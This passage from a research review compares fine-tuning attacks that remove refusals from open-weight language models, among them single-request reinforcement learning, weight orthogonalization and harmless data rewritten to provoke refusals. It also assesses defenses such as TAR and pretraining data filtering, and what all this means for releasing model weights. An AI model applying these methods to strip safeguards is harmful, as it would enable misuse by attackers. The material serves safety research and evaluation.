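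Testing more pairs of attacks also makes it more likely that researchers will find a large gap by chance, and four attacks form six pairs. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair, including those that a researcher might prefer not to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, for any gap to pass. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the attacks were equally strong.) In paired t-tests on the recalculated scores, the smallest p-value is about 0.02, for GRP-Oblit against TwinBreak, so none of the six gaps passes.

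The attacks may still differ in strength, because a t-test can miss real differences in a small sample with a few extreme results. Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting the size of each difference with a confidence interval rather than sorting findings into significant and insignificant ones.

### Matching the summary to the question

The next table applies several summaries to the same 15 recalculated scores.

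| Question | Summary | GRP-Oblit | Orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the attack do across the whole list? | Mean | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| How well does it do on a middling model? | Median | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| How well does it do apart from extreme results? | Mean of the middle nine | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| On how many models does it beat the other attack? | Wins | 11 | 4 |
| How much do its results vary? | Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.22 |
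| How badly can it fail? | Lowest score | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| How well can it do? | Highest score | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| How often does it do reasonably well? | Models above 0.7 | 15 | 10 |

The collapsed Ministral models affect the median less than the mean, but the median can hide failures. Orthogonalization could have scored zero on its seven worst models and still had a median of 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, roughly the middle nine of 15 models. It uses more of the data than the median, but it also discards the failures that matter to someone who needs a reliable attack.

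Counting wins weights every model equally, whatever the margin. GRP-Oblit's 11 wins include one by 68 points and one by less than a point. If the two attacks were equally strong and the models independent, one or the other would win at least 11 of 15 comparisons about 12 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues' strongest attack, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, has the opposite pattern, with a small lead in the mean but many wins. Reporting both the mean and the number of wins helps readers distinguish a small, consistent advantage from a large one on a few models.

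The share of models above a threshold depends on the threshold chosen. GRP-Oblit exceeded 0.7 on every model and orthogonalization did so on ten, but GRP-Oblit exceeded 0.9 on only one model, a Ministral model, while orthogonalization did so on two. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting this share for every threshold, so readers can choose the level they care about.

The worst case for an attacker committed to one method is the model on which that method has the least effect, while the worst case for a developer is the attack that does the most damage to the developer's model. An attacker who chose the best of the four attacks for each model in the Microsoft study would average 0.86, only 0.02 more than by always using GRP-Oblit.

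For each model, Hossain and colleagues report both the worst case for the developer and the average over the deliberate attacks. They use the worst case to measure the maximum risk, and the average to indicate how much searching an attacker might need to do. After these attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B's StrongREJECT score was 0.08 lower than its base version's on average, but only 0.04 lower in the worst case (0.85 compared with 0.89). An attacker who found the most effective method would therefore remove about half of its apparent advantage.

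## What do the results imply for the risk of post-training?

Training a model after its release can weaken its safeguards. An attacker may remove them on purpose, or a user may damage them by accident while adapting the model to other work. Accidental damage is usually milder and easier to fix, because the user would want to know about it.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

To imitate a well-meaning user, Hossain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,350 passages of text from books. This harmless training brought the model's average StrongREJECT score to 0.35, compared with 0.85 after the deliberate attacks.

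A typical accident would probably do less damage than the 0.35 suggests. As with the attacks, the researchers kept the most harmful of the 40 settings that stayed within their limit, whereas a real developer would keep the one that worked best for their own task. The 0.35 is therefore close to the worst result a developer could get by accident, and the median of the 40 settings would be a better estimate of a typical result. Book text is also an odd choice here, since most companies would fine-tune a chat model on requests and answers.

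*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary requests and answers weakened models' safety very little. The study fine-tuned three chat models on 1,000 harmless examples, and a language model graded their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On the AdvBench requests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score rose from 1.01 to 1.13 after this training.

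The same study found a kind of harmless data that does much more damage. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it sounds like a harmful one. Fine-tuning on normal answers to such requests teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, as harmful fine-tuning does. Wang and colleagues suspected that this change could spread to actually harmful requests. They rewrote harmless instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.2 percent of the rewritten requests before fine-tuning and 1.9 percent afterwards.

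The table shows how harmful the models' answers became after training on each kind of data. The figures are averages over three safety benchmarks, recalculated from the published scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless examples | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Harmless examples picked for their similarity to harmful data | 1.46 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
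| Harmless examples rewritten to provoke refusals | 2.60 | 2.78 | 2.01 |
| Harmful examples | 4.08 | 3.97 | 3.82 |

The rewritten examples moved the models a third to just over half of the way from the ordinary result to the harmful one. Llama Guard, the safety classifier, flagged none of these examples, partly because the researchers had already used another classifier to discard about 9 percent of what they generated. But a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service could do the same before uploading data.

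Provoking refusals was not enough to make an attack strong. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted the same four alarming keywords into harmless requests, either as a block at the end or scattered through the text. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused over 90 percent of the requests in each version. After training on the block version, it failed to refuse only 5 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 69 percent after training on the scattered version. Their explanation is that a model can learn to ignore words in a predictable place without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are reliable.

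Harmfulness after training also rose with the share of requests that the original model refused. The researchers paired the same 100 harmless answers with four sets of rewritten requests, of which the original model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent. Training on these sets gave harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03.

Nobody would produce data like this by accident, because the rewriting was aimed at one particular model's refusals. But a hospital or a security company might create something similar if it fine-tuned a model because it refused too many legitimate questions about drugs or malware. The study did not test data of that kind, and two other datasets built on the same idea weakened safety less.

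It is also unclear how much of this data a training set would need to contain. In sets of 1,000 examples, the model failed to refuse 11 percent of harmful requests when 10 percent of the examples were rewritten requests, and 94 percent when all of them were. Most of the increase came after rewritten requests passed 70 percent of the set. When the researchers instead kept all 1,000 rewritten examples and added up to 2,000 examples of summaries or mathematics, which lowered the share of rewritten examples, the model still failed to refuse at least 79 percent of harmful requests in all but one of the mixtures. The first result suggests that a small share is fairly safe, but the absolute number of rewritten examples may matter more than their share. Alternatively, mathematics and summaries may do little to preserve refusals.

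These high rates overstate the danger because they count any answer without a refusal phrase. When the rate was 94 percent, the average harmfulness score was only 2.47 out of 5.

Before training, a well-meaning developer should run the original model on the training requests and count how many it refuses. Screening the data for harmful content would not catch the problem. The developer should also test refusals again after training, because defenses can't be relied on to preserve them. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, CRL, a defense that changes how a model represents harmful requests, lowered the average score after harmless training only from 0.35 to 0.26. They found no evidence that RSN-Tune, a defense designed for this problem, helped at all, even when they ran its inventors' code.

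### What training on one request reveals

GRP-Oblit-1, the reinforcement-learning attack that uses a single request, shows most clearly how little training a deliberate attack needs. The request is fairly mild, yet training on it raised GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate (ASR) on Sorry-Bench from 13 to 93 percent, with increases even on subjects far removed from the request. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the attack suppresses safety behaviors that all these subjects share.

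This breadth is a little surprising given the keyword experiment. With only one training request, it would seem easiest for a model to learn to comply with that request alone. The results don't contradict each other, because the attack uses reinforcement learning and a harmful request, while the keyword experiment used supervised training and harmless requests. But the conditions Wang and colleagues identified may not apply to reinforcement learning.

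Gemma 3 12B's ratings of how harmful requests are also support a shared mechanism. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 out of 9. The rating fell for 93 percent of the 100 requests and rose for 3 percent, so the change was not confined to a few subjects. But with an average of 5.96, the altered model still rated most of these requests as fairly harmful, so lower ratings can't fully explain why it complies.

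The experiment on Gemma 2 9B's internal activations only partly supports the idea. Russinovich and colleagues estimated four refusal directions in the altered model and four in the original. Erasing the altered model's directions from the original model reduced its refusals much less than erasing its own, so the two sets only partly match.

After the researchers erased the original directions, the model refused 12 of 42 requests (28.6 percent). Putting the altered directions in their place brought refusals back up to 20 (47.6 percent). The altered directions therefore seem to carry part of the signal for refusal, though with so few requests the increase could be partly due to chance. The 12 refusals that remained after the erasure suggest that four directions in one layer don't account for all of the model's refusals.

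Together, the experiments make it likely that refusals on different subjects share a large component, but not that a single mechanism controls them all. The evidence comes from three different models, and nobody has shown that the model whose compliance spread most widely also changed its ratings or its internal directions in the same way.

The attack generalized less well in an image generator. Training on sexual prompts also made the model produce more violent and disturbing images, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. Russinovich and colleagues think that a language model already has the knowledge for most harmful answers, so the attack only has to stop it from refusing, whereas an image generator may never have learned to depict some of the subjects. If they are right, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge should be harder to misuse than one trained to withhold it.

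### Defenses that try to make refusals last

Most defenses for open-weight models instead try to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to two versions of Llama 3 8B and to Qwen3-8B, then attacked the defended models. No defense reliably resisted the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average score after deliberate attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, which is no better than guessing. With these defenses, the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the attacks.

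CTRL's method may not have caused the damage, since plain fine-tuning on the same data, without CTRL's treatment of it, hurt the model just as badly. The researchers used default settings for all seven defenses, and careful tuning reduced the loss of ability in five of the six cases they tried. But neither of the two tuned defenses became better at withstanding a full-strength attack.

TAR, which simulates attacks during training, showed the most promise, but the version its inventors released scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent without the defense. The drop is partly due to formatting, because the model failed to give the letter of its chosen option in 22 percent of its answers. But when Hossain and colleagues graded the content of the answers instead, the score rose only to 24 percent, so most of the drop reflects a real loss of capability.

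In return, the TAR model refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average after deliberate attacks, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. Since a refusal scores zero, TAR's average StrongREJECT score can't have been above 0.62. But under the worst attack it scored about 0.76, only 0.12 lower than the undefended model. TAR evidently stops some attacks much better than others, which helps little against an attacker who can try several and keep the most effective one. The lost ability, however, affects every ordinary user.

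The researchers' own version of TAR was weaker still. It lowered the average score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology. They removed pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which were about 8 percent of the total. In one version, they ran a trained classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

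They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on questions from WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can get 46 percent of the questions right by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they showed no apparent loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

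The filtered models held up far better under attack than models with circuit breaking. They resisted the full 10,000 steps of training on biology text, more than ten times as much training as the best defenses added after pretraining could withstand. Harmless training did not restore the filtered knowledge either. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

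Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that running it for longer would cost little more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and an attacker would need material that is actually dangerous. Their expectation seems plausible for an individual, but a government or a well-funded group could probably pay for the data.

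The conditions also favored filtering. The researchers took their list of suspicious terms from the same collection of biology papers they used for the attacks, and the test questions come from the same project. A developer filtering data for a commercial model would have to guess which knowledge an attacker will want. The models were small and had no chat training, so it isn't known how well the method works on large ones.

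One limit of filtering is that, however good the filter, a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in front of the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can find the right text may not need the model much. That is true of a single fact, but less true of a long project in which the model has to combine many documents.

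The other limit is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, their models were not consistently harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime can emerge without any particular document. Much of what the safety benchmarks test is this kind of tendency. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email, so filtering would do little to prevent either.

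### Repair after an attack

Further training can undo some of the damage, at least after weight orthogonalization. Halloran fine-tuned the orthogonalized models on ordinary instruction data and found that their success at writing attacks on other models fell by an average of 37.5 percent.

The 37.5 percent drop is larger than a return to the original behavior would produce. The orthogonalized models had succeeded 67.1 percent of the time on average, so a drop of that size would bring them to about 42 percent, well below the original models' 56.4 percent. This estimate is rough because the 37.5 percent averages the changes in individual models. The extra training may have made the models worse at this task as well as more reluctant to do it.

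This kind of repair helps someone who wants a safe model, such as a developer who has weakened one by accident or a company that has unknowingly downloaded an altered one. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who has no reason to run the repair and can keep a copy of the altered weights.

### What this means for releasing a model

For most open-weight models, how attacks rank should have little influence on the decision to release. The three strongest attacks in TamperBench have average scores within 0.03 of each other, and a small group could afford any of them.

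A model's capabilities once it stops refusing matter much more than the strength of the attack. Suppose one model can complete 5 percent of the steps in a dangerous project and another can complete 60 percent. A weaker attack makes each model comply 80 percent of the time, and a stronger one 90 percent. Switching to the stronger attack raises the first model's useful help from 4 to 4.5 percent of the steps, and the second model's from 48 to 54 percent. With either attack, the second model helps with twelve times as many steps as the first.

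Rankings do matter for testing, because a developer has to choose which attacks to use to find out what an altered model can do. An attack that damages the model will make it look less dangerous than it is, so a developer who tested only Halloran's jailbreak-tuned models would have underestimated the risk. Rankings also matter for a model with built-in defenses, since one type of attack may fail where another succeeds.

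Hossain and colleagues note that developers often test safety only on the original model. For open weights, a more realistic test would assume that the refusals are gone. The developer would remove them in several ways, keep the most capable resulting model, and measure how much it helps with dangerous tasks when it has search and other tools. An attacker might also train the model on specialist material, so the developer should try that too.

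OpenAI ran a test like this before it released the GPT-OSS models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes training GPT-OSS to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks. The trained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

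The comparison with existing open models is an important part of such a test. Releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one can already be downloaded, but a clearly more capable model gives attackers something they could not get before. The weakness of this reasoning is that a series of small steps can each look harmless and still add up to a large increase in risk.

The risk also depends on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organization, that open models trailed on benchmarks by 5 to 22 months. O'Brien and colleagues, also relying on work from 2024, put the lag at 6 to 12 months. Both estimates are too old to describe the gap in October 2026, but they give a rough idea of the time available. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with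 basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. A lag of 5 to 22 months would put the first comparable open model between October 2025 and March 2027. This assumes that open models catch up in dangerous abilities as quickly as they do on benchmarks, which they may not.

These results don't make a general case against open weights. Open weights let people study and adapt models that would be far too expensive for them to train, and they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. They also help safety research. Nearly every attack and defense discussed here was tested on models that anyone can download, and outsiders could not have found the weaknesses in TAR or CTRL without the weights. Closed models can also be attacked this way, since some companies let customers fine-tune them.

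The main difference is that a company can shut down a closed model or add new filters when it discovers a problem, but it can't recall the copies of an open one. This hardly matters for a model that could give little help with serious harm even without its refusals, and the benefits are a strong argument for releasing it. If a model could give a lot of help, its refusals are a poor reason to release it, because someone will probably remove them. If the danger comes from a narrow body of knowledge, the developer could leave that knowledge out during pretraining and still release a model that is useful for nearly everything else. The developer has to decide this early, because removing the knowledge this way after the model is finished would mean training it again from the start.
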